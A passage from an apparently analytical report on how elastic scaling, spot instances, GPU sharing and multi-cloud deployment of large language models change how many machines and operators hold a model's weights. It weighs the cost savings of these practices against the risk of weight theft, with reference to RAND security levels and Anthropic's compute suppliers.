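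FastEEP instead changes the number of accelerators within a running replica. When demand falls, the system moves requests off some accelerators, makes sure the remaining ones hold every expert, and frees the memory on the others. The processes on the freed accelerators stay alive with their compiled code and settings. When demand returns, they fetch the weights again from accelerators that are still serving.

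Feng and colleagues compared three ways of moving between 4, 8, 12 and 16 accelerators. They used six models, but the built-in resizing in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, failed on two of them.

| Method | Time to resize | Output stops, 8 to 4 accelerators | Output stops, 4 to 8 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 126–293 seconds | 141 seconds | 149 seconds |
| vLLM's built-in resizing | 36.4–92.0 seconds | 31 seconds | 44 seconds |
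| FastEEP | 4.2–13.4 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 7.3 seconds |

Refilling the weights took a small part of the time. In one expansion from 4 to 8 accelerators, it took 0.85 of the 7.15 seconds. The tests used only 16 accelerators in two servers. Feng and colleagues expect the method to work on larger clusters but have not shown that it does.

FastEEP can only use accelerators that were part of the replica at startup. This limits its flexibility, but also caps the number of machines that receive weights from it. Freed accelerators can discard their weights while idle.

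Shrinking a replica concentrates the weights on the machines that remain. In DeepSeek-V3, experts make up 97% of the parameters. If a replica spreads the experts evenly over 16 servers and each server also holds the other 3%, each has about 9% of the model. When the replica shrinks to four servers, each has about 27%. RAND cautions that even a quarter of a model might provide dangerous capabilities.

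Some systems copy even smaller pieces. *Unlock the Potential of Fine-grained LLM Serving via Dynamic Module Scaling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that copies or moves single layers between accelerators. Each operation took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 8 to 25 seconds to adjust a whole 13-billion-parameter instance. The system cut costs by 46%. In a heavily loaded test, moving one of the model's 40 layers to another accelerator reduced the delay by about 70%.

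HydraServe first splits a model across several servers so they can fetch it in parallel, then merges the parts into one replica once the model is running. According to *LLMs in Cloud*, this makes cold starts 1.7 to 4.7 times faster. A server may therefore hold part of the model only briefly.

Partial copies are harder to control than full ones. RAND's SL3 rule requires approval for copying the full weights, but forty transfers of one layer each add up to a full copy of a forty-layer model. A developer that requires such approval would need to keep a running total of what each machine has received.

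### Peak machines and monthly machines

Suppose a developer needs 400 machines at night and 1,000 for twelve hours during the day, so it adds 600 every morning and releases them every evening. At each day's peak, 1,000 machines hold the weights, but the total number that have held them after 30 days depends on where the 600 come from.

With a fixed pool, the operator adds the same 600 machines each morning, so the number that hold the weights during the month stays at 1,000. With a changing pool, the operator might pick 600 at random each day from 6,000 machines that it also rents to others. Each machine has a 90% chance of being left out on a given day and a 0.9^30, or 4.2%, chance of being left out all month, so about 5,750 of the 6,000 will hold the weights at some point. The 400 night machines bring the total to about 6,150.

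| Where the 600 day machines come from | Machines at the peak | Machines that held the weights during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 540 return each day, 60 are new | 1,000 | 2,740 |
| Random choice from 6,000 | 1,000 | about 6,150 |
| New machines every day | 1,000 | 18,400 |

The model runs for the same number of machine-hours in every row, but the rows differ in how many disks and memories somebody has to clear and how many other customers use those machines afterwards. If each machine keeps an unencrypted file, choosing machines at random leaves about 5,150 machines that hold a copy but aren't serving the model at the month's peak.

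The extra risk may still be modest if one operator owns all the machines, since they mostly share the same weaknesses. Over a year, nearly all 6,400 machines would have held the weights. At the one-in-a-million chance of theft per machine assumed earlier, they would add about 0.6 percentage points to the operator's shared risk of 1%, compared with 0.1 for the fixed pool. But that assumption covers only rare accidents, and the chance per machine is probably much higher if a developer leaves readable files on machines that strangers rent the next day.

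A fixed pool costs more if the 600 machines are idle at night. At $24 an hour each, twelve idle hours come to $172,800 a day. The developer avoids much of this cost if it has its own research to run on them. It could also ask the operator to assign it the machines it used the day before, and accept new ones only when those are busy.

Local disk copies give the developer a commercial reason to reuse the same machines, because those machines already have the file and start sooner. Direct transfer removes that reason, since any machine on the fast network can load the weights equally quickly, whether or not it has held them before. BlitzScale's method therefore leaves fewer copies behind but makes it easier to use new machines, so the number of machines that receive the weights each month stays low only if the developer deliberately limits the pool.

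### What is known about the largest laboratories

Most of these measurements come from universities and Huawei, and they mainly concern openly available models, whose weights nobody needs to keep secret. Few of the papers discuss theft. No frontier laboratory appears to have published how many replicas of its models it starts and stops in a day, whether it caches weights on disk or in host memory, or how often it replaces the machines that run them.

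The largest laboratories may scale up and down less than these systems do. When demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic says it does, a laboratory has little reason to switch replicas off. Anthropic also manages its computing as a single pool, so it could keep machines under its control by giving them to researchers at night instead of returning them to a cloud company. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic does this, or what happens to the weights on machines it rents briefly and then returns.

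## Spot instances and short-notice capacity

A *spot instance* is a spare machine that a cloud provider rents out at a discount and may take back at short notice when it needs the capacity. Unlike with autoscaling, the developer doesn't decide when the machine leaves its fleet. In research systems, spot machines have cut the cost of serving by roughly 30 to 55%. But every machine the provider takes back has held weights, and another customer may be using it minutes later.

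### Discount, notice and what stays behind

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers spare machines, called *spot instances*, at "steep discounts in exchange for returning them" (AWS, *Spot Instance interruptions*). The usual alternative is an *on-demand* machine, which costs more but which customers can keep for as long as they pay. *SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that spot GPUs cost 8 to 50% of the on-demand price in October 2024. A spot Nvidia A100 cost 10% of the on-demand price on AWS, 33% on Google's cloud and 50% on Microsoft's Azure.

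AWS gives two minutes' notice before it takes back a spot machine. Google and Azure give 30 seconds, and Alibaba gives five minutes. Mao and colleagues point out that providers promise only to try to give notice, so they may take a machine back without warning.

When AWS interrupts a spot instance, it terminates the machine by default, but the customer can choose to have it stopped or hibernated instead, according to AWS's *Behavior of Spot Instance interruptions*. After termination, the developer can't reach the machine's own disks and has to trust the provider to erase them. Stopping keeps the attached disk for later use. Hibernating also writes the contents of host memory to disk, which could turn a temporary readable copy of the weights into a lasting one. AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices* adds that hibernation begins immediately, rather than two minutes after the notice.

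Two minutes' notice is enough time to overwrite a GPU's memory but not a large disk. An H100 can write about 3,350 gigabytes per second to its memory, so overwriting all 80 gigabytes takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting a terabyte on a disk that writes 2 gigabytes per second takes over eight minutes. A developer that uses spot machines therefore needs to encrypt the disk from the start, so that deleting the key makes the data unreadable.

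### Why spot GPUs are unreliable

Spot GPUs are much scarcer than ordinary spot machines. In traces that Mao and colleagues compared, spot machines with GPUs were available 17 to 90% of the time, compared with 96 to 99.9% for those without. *ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one AWS region, over six days in March 2026, H100s were available 28.64% of the time and the newer B200s were never available.

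Providers also tend to take back many machines at once. In *Ding-Dong Ditch*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,635 interruptions on AWS and Azure. In 92.9% of cases, the provider took back another machine of the same type in the same *availability zone* (a separate group of data centers within a cloud region) within three minutes. Machines of the same type and zone come from a common pool, so a shortage affects all of them.

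A replacement for a reclaimed spot instance can be ready too late. Mao and colleagues needed 183 seconds to start an AWS machine and load a model with only 7 billion parameters, about a minute longer than the two-minute notice AWS gives.

### SpotServe: splitting the model again

Each replica, or running copy, of a large model is spread over several machines, and losing one machine stops the whole replica. *SpotServe* (Miao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tries to keep the remaining machines in use. In one example, a model with 20 billion parameters runs as two replicas of 16 GPUs each. When the provider takes back one machine with four GPUs, a simpler system loses a whole replica. SpotServe splits the model differently and runs both replicas on 12 GPUs each.

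During the notice period, the system works out which machine should hold which part of the model so that as many weights as possible stay where they are. It then sends the missing parts between machines, along with the intermediate results of unfinished answers, so that users' requests continue where they stopped. If every copy of a part is gone, the system reloads it from disk or cloud storage.

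SpotServe cut costs by up to 54% compared with on-demand machines. Average response time rose by less than 18%, but the slowest 1% of requests took up to 90% longer. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters and ran on Nvidia T4s, which were already old.

In the 20-billion-parameter example, each machine's share of the model rises from a quarter to a third. All the weights remain within one group of machines, so the method adds few new places to steal them from. But it can't help when a whole region runs out of spot machines. When Mao and colleagues tested SpotServe in single regions, between 2% and 76% of requests failed, depending on the region.

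### SkyServe: spreading replicas over regions and clouds

Mao and colleagues built SkyServe around the observation that shortages in different regions rarely coincide. Its policy works as follows:

1. The system estimates from recent traffic how many replicas it needs, then adds a few spare spot replicas.
2. It keeps one list of zones that seem to have spot machines and another of zones that have recently taken machines back. It places each new replica in a zone from the first list, preferably one where it has no replica yet, and picks the cheapest of these.
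3. When a provider takes back a machine, its zone moves to the second list. A successful launch moves the zone back. If fewer than two zones remain on the first list, all zones return to it, so that the system doesn't put every replica in the same place.
4. When spot replicas are missing, the system starts on-demand replicas while it continues to look for spot machines. It shuts the on-demand replicas down once enough spot replicas are ready.

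If T is the target number of replicas, E the number of spares and S the number of spot replicas that are ready, the system aims for this many on-demand replicas:

on-demand replicas = min(T, T + E − S)

Suppose the service needs ten replicas and keeps two spares. With 12 spot replicas ready, it needs no on-demand ones. If it loses three, it starts three on-demand replicas, and the two spares make up for two of the lost ones until the new replicas are ready. If it loses all 12, it starts ten on-demand replicas.

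In the tests, a server with eight A10G GPUs cost $16.30 an hour on demand and $4.90 as a spot machine. At those prices, ten on-demand servers would cost $163 an hour, while twelve spot servers would cost $59, a saving of 64%. The saving falls to 43% with nine spot and three on-demand servers, which would cost $93, and to zero when no spot servers are available.

Mao and colleagues ran SkyServe on AWS for about 22 hours alongside other systems, with 133,000 requests in total. In the main test, each replica ran Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. SkyServe cost 41 to 44% less than using on-demand machines alone, and fewer than 1% of its requests failed. With AWS's tool for mixing spot and on-demand machines, 36% of requests failed when spot machines were scarce. With a pool of only spot machines, 49 to 94% failed.

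Averaged over the tests, SkyServe's median response time was 2.3 times better than that of other systems using spot machines, and its 90th and 99th percentiles were 2.1 times better. Mao and colleagues don't claim that SkyServe is faster than an on-demand fleet. The comparison also favoured SkyServe because it could use machines in Ohio, Oregon and Frankfurt, while the other systems could use only those in Oregon.

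A fairer test replayed recorded shortages and let the rival placement rules use several regions too. SkyServe had enough replicas 99 to 100% of the time, compared with 27 to 63% for spreading spot replicas evenly and 82 to 99% for trying zones in turn. SkyServe still cost 42 to 55% less than on-demand machines.

For the hypothetical server from earlier, a 43% saving would cut the cost of a million tokens from $1.11 to $0.63. At a price of $2 per million tokens, the gross margin would rise from 44% to 68%. That gives a developer that has to pay for every machine it uses a strong reason to consider spot instances.

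### How reliable spot capacity widens exposure

If each of three regions lacks spot machines a third of the time, independently of the others, all three lack them only 3.7% of the time. Adding independent regions therefore makes the service more reliable, since it needs machines in only one of them. It also makes the weights less secure, because thieves can steal them from any region.

The added risk is largest when the new location belongs to a second cloud company, because that adds an operator. Regions of one cloud share much of their software, though they may be under different governments. SkyServe's live tests used only AWS, so its 43% saving didn't depend on a second operator. Developers can list the permitted clouds and regions in SkyServe's configuration file, but if they list none, the system may use every location available to it.

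Each region also needs the weights stored nearby. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for *batch jobs*, such as training runs or overnight document processing, which can pause when machines are scarce. When the system moves a job, it copies the saved model into storage in the new region while the new machine is still starting. That copy stays there after the machine is gone unless somebody deletes it.

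The cost of moving data does little to discourage such copying. Li and colleagues put transfers out of American and European regions at 2 cents per gigabyte, so moving a terabyte costs $20, less than an hour on the $24 server. SkyNomad mostly kept a job with 500 gigabytes of saved data within one region, but it was comparing the transfer charge with modest differences in spot prices. A developer whose service is about to fail would readily pay $20 to move it.

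The number of different machines the developer uses can grow quickly too. Li and colleagues found that a group of 16 spot H100s typically lasted from under an hour to over 20 hours, depending on the region. If 200 spot machines last ten hours on average, the developer has to find about 14,400 replacements in 30 days. Some will be machines it has used before, but the provider chooses which ones it gets.

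This turnover is worse for security than ordinary autoscaling, where a developer can clear a machine and check the result before releasing it at night. A provider usually reclaims a spot machine because another customer wants that type, so the next tenant may arrive almost immediately. Even if a spot server has only one tenant at a time, it can have dozens over a month, which hardly fits RAND's SL3 rule against sharing machines with other organisations.

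### Saving money with fewer locations

A developer can keep much of the saving from spot instances without sending its weights to every available location. In simulations with H100s on Google's cloud, SkyNomad completed a batch job for about $650 when it could choose from all 13 zones, and for about $700 when it had to stay within three American regions. Live serving is less flexible because users won't wait for cheap machines to become available again.

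ShuntServe instead stays in one region and combines different types of GPU. Jeong and colleagues found that medium-sized GPUs were often available when the largest ones weren't. When the system loses a machine, the replacement downloads only its own part of the model. Preparing the replacement took 111 seconds on average, just within AWS's notice period, and the old machine kept working during that time. ShuntServe improved cost efficiency by about 31% over on-demand machines. That is less than SkyServe's saving, though the two studies used different machines and measures. All the GPUs came from Nvidia, so combining them didn't require another manufacturer's software.

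Developers can also check whether spot capacity is available without sending any weights. Kim and colleagues request a machine and cancel as soon as the provider accepts, before the machine starts. They used the responses to predict availability an hour ahead fairly well, scoring 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. With such a forecast, a developer could move its weights off an at-risk machine long before the official notice.

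### Do frontier developers use spot machines?

No public evidence shows that any developer serves its secret frontier weights from spot instances. Mao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that industry had not adopted spot instances for serving AI models, mainly because providers take them back and they are often unavailable. The serving experiments described here all used openly available models, and the work from 2026 doesn't report a frontier laboratory serving its own models this way.

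Larger models are also less suited to spot machines. ShuntServe produced about 9% fewer answers than an on-demand fleet when serving a 70-billion-parameter model, but only about 1% fewer when serving a 32-billion-parameter one. A smaller model needs fewer machines per replica, so each interruption stops less of the service. A terabyte of weights needs at least two H100 servers at once, and in the region Jeong and colleagues used, even single H100s were usually unavailable.

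Spot instances are currently a poor source of computing for the largest laboratories because GPUs are scarce. Providers sell as spot only the capacity that nobody has rented at full price, and little is left when laboratories are competing for GPUs. In a glut, more spot machines would be available at the same time as falling prices gave developers more reason to save money.

Some developers already sell spare capacity themselves. *Bridging Agent Semantics with Spot Capacity* (Yu, 2026) describes the discounted "Flex" and "Batch" services through which model providers offer slower or less certain answers. Yu proposes a more flexible version in which a customer pays a reduced price if an answer arrives in time, and otherwise pays nothing and repeats the request at full price. If the reduced price is half the normal one and 80% of attempts succeed, the customer's expected bill falls by 40%.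 The proposal has not been tested in a working service, but it shows how a developer could make better use of its idle machines without copying the weights to machines owned by others.

### Whole sites at short notice

Spot machines are cheap because the provider can take them back. The computing that Anthropic rents at short notice is expensive. A developer with a short-notice contract normally keeps the machines until the contract ends, and may rent a whole site from a company such as SpaceX.

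The two arrangements leave time for different protections. The table assumes that a site becomes available four weeks after the developer signs the contract.

| | Spot machine | Whole site at short notice |
|---|---|---|
| Time before weights arrive | Minutes | Four weeks |
| Time to clear the machines | 30 seconds to 5 minutes, if the notice comes | Planned in advance |
| Feasible protections | Encrypted disks, automatic software checks, automatic deletion of keys | The same, plus the developer's own network equipment, limits on outgoing data, control of doors and basic staff checks |
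| Protections that take too long | Any inspection of the machine or building | Major building work, thorough vetting of staff, replacement of suspect hardware |
| Main addition to exposure | Many machines, often with new tenants soon afterwards | A new operator, if it has not held the weights before |

Spot machines depend almost entirely on protections the developer has prepared in advance. One is *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a report of the software a machine is running. The developer's key server can check the report in seconds and withhold the key if anything is wrong. The developer can also vet a cloud provider once and then rent from it many times.

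A whole new site may still be riskier than spot machines, because it may well bring in another operator, while spot machines from a cloud that already holds the weights do not. Four weeks is enough to install a device that limits outgoing data, but probably not to find out whether an administrator works for a foreign intelligence service. A developer in a hurry could first use the new site for work that doesn't need its most valuable weights, and move those weights there only after the slower checks are complete.

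## Utilization targets and the sharing of accelerators

Before renting another site, a developer can try to get more work out of the machines it already has. Doubling utilization roughly halves the cost of a token, and there is usually room to increase it because operators size their fleets for busy moments. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a day of Microsoft traffic in which the peak rate, measured by the minute, was 1.7 times the average. A fleet built for that peak averages at most 59% utilization. In one five-minute window, the peak rate, measured by the second, was 4.2 times the window's average, so a fleet built for that second would average 24% utilization over the window.

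When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of production traffic on eight Nvidia H800s, the chips averaged only 18.9% compute utilization. (Hardware counters of this kind measure how busy a chip is, which is related to the share of possible tokens it produces but not identical.)

An operator can fill idle time by keeping several models on one chip, swapping models in and out as requests arrive, or lending serving machines to other jobs when there are few customers.

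### Several models on one chip

Models held together in an accelerator's memory can take turns without any loading delay, but only a few fit. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average model on Alibaba's cloud marketplace takes up 25.1 gigabytes, so a chip with 80 gigabytes holds two or three and has little memory left for conversations. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues) eases this limit by moving memory between models as demand shifts.

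Wu and colleagues' system copies single layers of a model into spare memory on accelerators that already run a different model. In their test, 20 to 40% of a GPU's resources went unused at low request rates.

A frontier model that fills sixteen accelerators leaves no room for another of its size, but a small model might fit in the remaining space. The small model's serving program then runs on the same server, often under the same driver. Inside one developer, that program is another product team's software, and on a cloud it may be another customer's. A thief who breaks into this less carefully guarded program is already on a server that holds the frontier model's weights.

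### Aegaeon: swapping models in the middle of an answer

Swapping suits operators that offer many rarely used models. Xiang and colleagues found that 94.1% of 779 models on Alibaba's marketplace received 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

Earlier systems swapped a model out only after it had finished its current requests. That saves less than one might expect, because answers take a long time to write. If requests for each of M models arrive at random at a rate λ, and each takes T seconds, the average number of busy models is:

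busy models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

If each of 100 models receives 0.037 requests per second and each request takes 16.8 seconds, just over 46 of the models are busy at any moment, even though the whole marketplace receives fewer than four requests a second. An operator would still need about one GPU for every two models.

Aegaeon swaps models between tokens instead. This works because a chip generates tokens faster than people need to read them. Suppose a reader needs a token every 100 milliseconds and the chip produces one every 25. Three models take turns on the chip, and switching between them takes three seconds per round in total. Each model runs for three seconds and generates 120 tokens of every answer in its batch, enough for 12 seconds of reading. The three turns and the switching also take 12 seconds, so each model's next turn comes just as its readers run out of text.

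A switch has four steps:

1. Aegaeon copies the intermediate results of unfinished answers to host memory.
2. It frees the accelerator's memory by resetting a pointer. This takes almost no time, but it only marks the space as free.
3. It loads the next model from a cache in host memory that all the server's accelerators share. If there is room, it has already fetched that model while the previous one was running.
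4. It brings back the next model's intermediate results and continues its answers.

Aegaeon keeps the serving engine running while it switches models. Starting a new engine for a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 26.9 seconds, whereas Aegaeon switches in under a second, and almost instantly in about half of cases.

In tests, Aegaeon served 70 models on 16 GPUs. Xiang and colleagues report this as seven models per GPU, but they count only the ten GPUs that generated answers. Including the six that processed prompts, the figure is 4.4. Aegaeon no longer did better than keeping models resident in GPU memory when the first token was due within two seconds and later ones every 20 milliseconds.

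In production, Aegaeon cut the number of Nvidia H20 GPUs serving 47 models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Average GPU utilization had ranged from 13.3% to 33.9%, depending on the model, and rose to 48.1%. Xiang and colleagues saw no missed response-time targets over 70 hours. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has deployed Aegaeon's core technologies in Model Studio, its marketplace.

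The 82% saving applies to rarely used models. If Alibaba achieved it on all of the 17.7% of its GPUs that serve such models, its fleet would shrink by about 14.5%. Much of the saving seems to come from pooling spare capacity. One copy of each of the 47 models would have needed only 104 GPUs, so most of the original 1,192 must have held extra copies for bursts of demand and breakdowns. A frontier developer with a few very popular models has less to gain, though it may keep older versions online for a small number of customers.

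Pooling gathers many models in one place. In the paper's example, the shared cache takes up 640 gigabytes of a server's host memory, enough for 25 models of average size, so an attacker who broke into the server could steal all of them. After a swap, the previous model's weights also stay in accelerator memory until they are overwritten. Decrypting weights at every swap would slow switching.

### Lending serving machines at quiet hours

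The Chinese developer DeepSeek serves customers from all its machines at peak hours. At night it serves them from fewer machines and uses the rest for research and training, according to a statement reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it loses little if a research job can read them on a reassigned machine.

Other operators lend machines for minutes at a time. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, studied 1,100 GPUs that served lightly used models at the Chinese company Ant Group. If each model were put to sleep after a minute without requests, about 38% of GPU time would be free for other work. They call this an upper bound because it assumes, among other things, that all of a service's replicas are idle at the same time. About 3,000 more GPUs served models with no customer traffic, which Ant Group kept ready for tests or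 in case it had to return to an older version.

Lending a model's GPUs to other jobs depends on waking the model quickly. A sleeping model's weights stay in host memory, so GLM-5.2, a large open model, wakes in three to four seconds. Starting it from scratch takes over four minutes, and with a four-minute restart, less than 8% of GPU time could be lent without missing the response-time targets. Operators therefore have a strong commercial reason to leave the weights in the machine while somebody else's job uses its GPUs.

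Shi and colleagues ran a customer-facing model alongside other work on one eight-GPU server for four hours. The accelerators were computing 51.5% of the time, compared with 1% when the customer-facing model ran alone. The slowest 1% of customers waited at least ten seconds for their first token.

Tencent keeps a batch job and a customer-serving job in accelerator memory at the same time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Valve* that the system pauses the batch job within a millisecond when a customer's request arrives. On 8,054 GPUs, batch jobs ran 34.6% of the time and did the work of 2,170 dedicated GPUs. Customers waited less than 5% longer for the first token. Tencent inserts its own code into the serving program and changes one line of the GPU driver. The inserted code controls both jobs on every machine, so a flaw in it would be a weakness across the fleet.

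Gao and colleagues lend serving GPUs to *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. These attempts took over 70% of training time. Running some of them on serving GPUs made training 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than in systems with a fixed number of GPUs.

After each training step, the system also copies the updated weights to the serving machines, which may be in another data center. A developer that had kept its next model off the machines its customers use would give up that separation, and a thief with access to those machines could steal a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

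### Colleagues, agents and other customers

Lending machines only to a developer's own researchers, and the programs they start, can still break RAND's SL3 caps, which allow at most 50 people to work with the weights directly. If 30 engineers run the serving fleet and lend it every night to 300 researchers who have full control of their machines, 330 people can reach any weights left on it. The number stays at 30 if the researchers' jobs run inside a restricted environment and cannot read host memory.

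AI agents that run experiments are another new kind of user. They write code and run it, often without anyone reading it first. During reinforcement learning, an agent's tools can run on separate machines, so the borrowed accelerators only have to generate its text. But an agent that develops training software has to run its own code on accelerators. If it does this on a borrowed serving machine, it needs at least the restrictions that apply to a researcher, because it can try far more things in a night.

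The simplest protection is to delete the weights before lending the machine. For an overnight loan, a four-minute restart is short compared with eight hours of work. Many other idle periods are also long compared with a restart. Shi and colleagues found that 59% of idle GPU time came in stretches of an hour or more. For shorter loans, a machine could copy the weights back from a running replica, as Feng and colleagues already do when they pass freed GPUs to other services.

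The risk to a model's weights on a shared server depends on what the other customers can do. Customers of a marketplace like Alibaba's mostly send text, and Alibaba runs the programs that answer it. But a cloud that rents out parts of a server lets strangers run their own software on it. The model's developer can't vet them or see what they run, and RAND's SL3 rules out such sharing altogether.

### What splitting a chip separates

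Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one accelerator into up to seven parts. Each has its own computing units and share of the accelerator's memory, and a program in one part can't read the memory of another. The parts still share the server's main processor, host memory and administrators, and usually the same driver. Splitting the chip therefore doesn't protect a copy of the weights kept in host memory while a model is idle.

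It is also of little use for the largest models, which need many whole chips. Shi and colleagues note that GPUs can't yet be divided as finely as ordinary processors, so they allocate accelerators in whole groups and allow only one active model per group. Tenants then use the same accelerators at different times, and the protection depends on what the earlier tenant leaves on them.

Software outside the chip can fail too. In September 2024, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which many hosts use to give customers' programs access to GPUs. A customer running a malicious program could have taken control of the whole server and reached other customers' models and data. Dividing the chip would have given little protection against someone with that control. Wiz found the flaw through research, not after a known theft, and Nvidia released a fix.

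### When fewer machines outweigh more tenants

Higher utilization might also reduce exposure, because fewer machines can serve the same demand. Suppose customers need the output of 300 fully busy machines. At 30% utilization the developer needs 1,000 machines, and at 60% it needs 500.

The table uses the earlier assumptions of a 1% annual risk shared by all of an operator's machines and a separate one-in-a-million risk for each machine. It also assumes that jobs from vetted staff add 0.01 percentage points and that outside customers who run their own code add 0.5. These figures are illustrations, not estimates.

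| Fleet | Annual risk of theft |
|---|---|
| One operator, 1,000 machines, no sharing | 1.10% |
| One operator, 500 machines, shared with vetted staff | 1.06% |
| One operator, 500 machines, shared with outside customers | 1.54% |
| Two operators, 1,000 machines, no sharing | 2.09% |

Removing 500 machines lowers the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, which is enough to offset careful sharing among staff but not the outside customers. If the smaller fleet lets the developer leave its second operator, the risk falls from 2.09% to 1.54% even with outside customers on the machines. For small risks, sharing makes the weights safer when:

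risk from new tenants < machines removed × risk per machine + risk of operators dropped

Aegaeon leaves Alibaba with far fewer machines to guard, but a particular model's weights could be on more machines than before. Each of the 47 models previously had 25 GPUs on average, which could fit in four eight-GPU servers. The new pool of 213 GPUs fills about 27 such servers, and many of them may hold a given model in host memory.

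Lending has a similar limitation. The batch jobs would otherwise have needed the 2,170 GPUs that Tencent saved. The customer-facing models still occupy as many machines as before, and now share them with batch jobs. Their exposure falls only if the batch jobs use the same secret models and would otherwise have required more copies elsewhere.

A developer that can't meet demand will probably use any capacity it frees to serve more customers rather than shrink its fleet, but it may need less new capacity. For a company in Anthropic's position, which rents expensive computing at short notice, the best security argument for higher utilization is that it could make the next outside site unnecessary.

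## Running one model in many companies' data centers

Anthropic names eight computing suppliers in its S-1, six of which rent out machines they run themselves. If it relied on only one of these operators, thieves would have only one company besides Anthropic to break into. But several commercial pressures lead developers to use more than one operator.

### Why developers spread out

The most urgent reason to use many companies' data centers is the shortage of machines. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that, in a draft prospectus Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply, which would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A developer short of compute takes machines from whichever company can supply them soonest, even one that has never held its weights before.

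Using several suppliers also gives a developer more bargaining power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic and develop models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. If Claude ran on only one of these clouds, the company that owns it could raise prices or hold back capacity, and Anthropic would have no other supplier to turn to. Anthropic has therefore built software that distributes work across several makes of chip, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

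Most of this power disappears once the contracts are signed. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that, for about 80% of the commitments in the draft prospectus, Anthropic either can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the machines.

A developer with several sites can also keep running when one fails. If it loses one of six equal sites, it still has five-sixths of its capacity, but the other five can't take over the lost work if they are already full. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports Anthropic's warning that its other infrastructure might not make up for the loss of a large site. Extra sites also don't help if the supply of new chips stops. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic depends on advanced chips made in Taiwan.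 That dependence is the same whichever company's data center houses the chips.

Another reason to run a model in several companies' data centers is that many large businesses already buy their computing from one cloud and have contracts and security approvals there. Adding Claude to that account is easier than approving a new supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

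This convenience is expensive for Anthropic. It spent $3.1 billion, about 19% of its revenue, on partner fees and marketing in the first half of 2026. A security measure that made serving 10% more expensive would have cost about a thirteenth as much. Only part of the $3.1 billion went to the cloud companies, and the rest was ordinary marketing, but the total suggests that Anthropic will pay far more to reach customers than many protections would cost.

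Finally, some customers may not send their data abroad, so the developer has to serve them from machines in their own country or region.

### Who controls the machines

How much a new site adds to the weights' exposure depends on who can reach them there. That in turn depends on who controls physical access to the machines, the encryption keys, and the *host software*, which runs underneath the serving software, starting each machine and managing its memory. The table shows how developers and operators might typically divide these controls, though individual contracts can differ.

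| Arrangement | Host software | Physical access | Keys to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own or leased site | Developer | Developer's staff, plus the landlord's or contractor's technicians if it leases the site | Developer |
| Rented cloud machines | Cloud, at least at the lowest level | Cloud | Developer can hold them, but must release them to the machine for serving |
| Cloud's own service, with the model running inside it | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud, or shared with the developer |

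Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is moving some of its computing onto leased chips that other companies host in dedicated data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. UA.News reports that these partners provide the property and power and run the sites day to day.

Anthropic therefore owns little of the infrastructure it controls. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. A contractor's technicians will presumably still replace failed drives and cables in these buildings. But if Anthropic chooses the host software and holds the keys, a technician would find it much harder to steal the weights than would a cloud administrator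 who can already log in.

Holding the decryption keys protects the weights less on rented machines. The developer can withhold a key from a machine it distrusts, but once it releases the key, the cloud provider can usually read the decrypted weights through the host software.

A cloud that sells a model under its own service needs a copy of the weights only if it runs the model itself. It may instead handle the sale and billing and pass each request to the developer's machines. Claude's availability on three clouds could therefore add anywhere from zero to three operators that hold the weights. Letting a cloud run the model fits poorly with RAND's SL3, which bars third-party services from accessing the weights.

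Resale also gives the developer less control over who its customers are. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's checks on customers vary by sales channel. This makes it harder to keep out someone who wants to misuse Claude or train an imitation on its answers, even if the weights never leave Anthropic's machines.

### Anthropic's suppliers

The contracts below come from Tom's Hardware's summary of the October 2026 S-1. The S-1 gives no figures in gigawatts, the usual measure of a data center's size, so the capacities come from earlier announcements. Google's is from Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025), Amazon's is from InterCapital's page for investors, *Meet the father of Claude*, and Microsoft's is from tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

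| Supplier | Chips | Contract | Announced capacity | Does Claude serve customers there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Serving capacity planned in Europe and Asia |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Over 1 GW in 2026 | Not stated |
| Broadcom | TPUs, on lease | About $161.2 billion in rent over five-year leases | Some online in 2026, more from 2027 | Not stated; Broadcom leases out the equipment |
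| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | Estimated $125–150 billion | Planned for 2028 to 2031 | Not yet |
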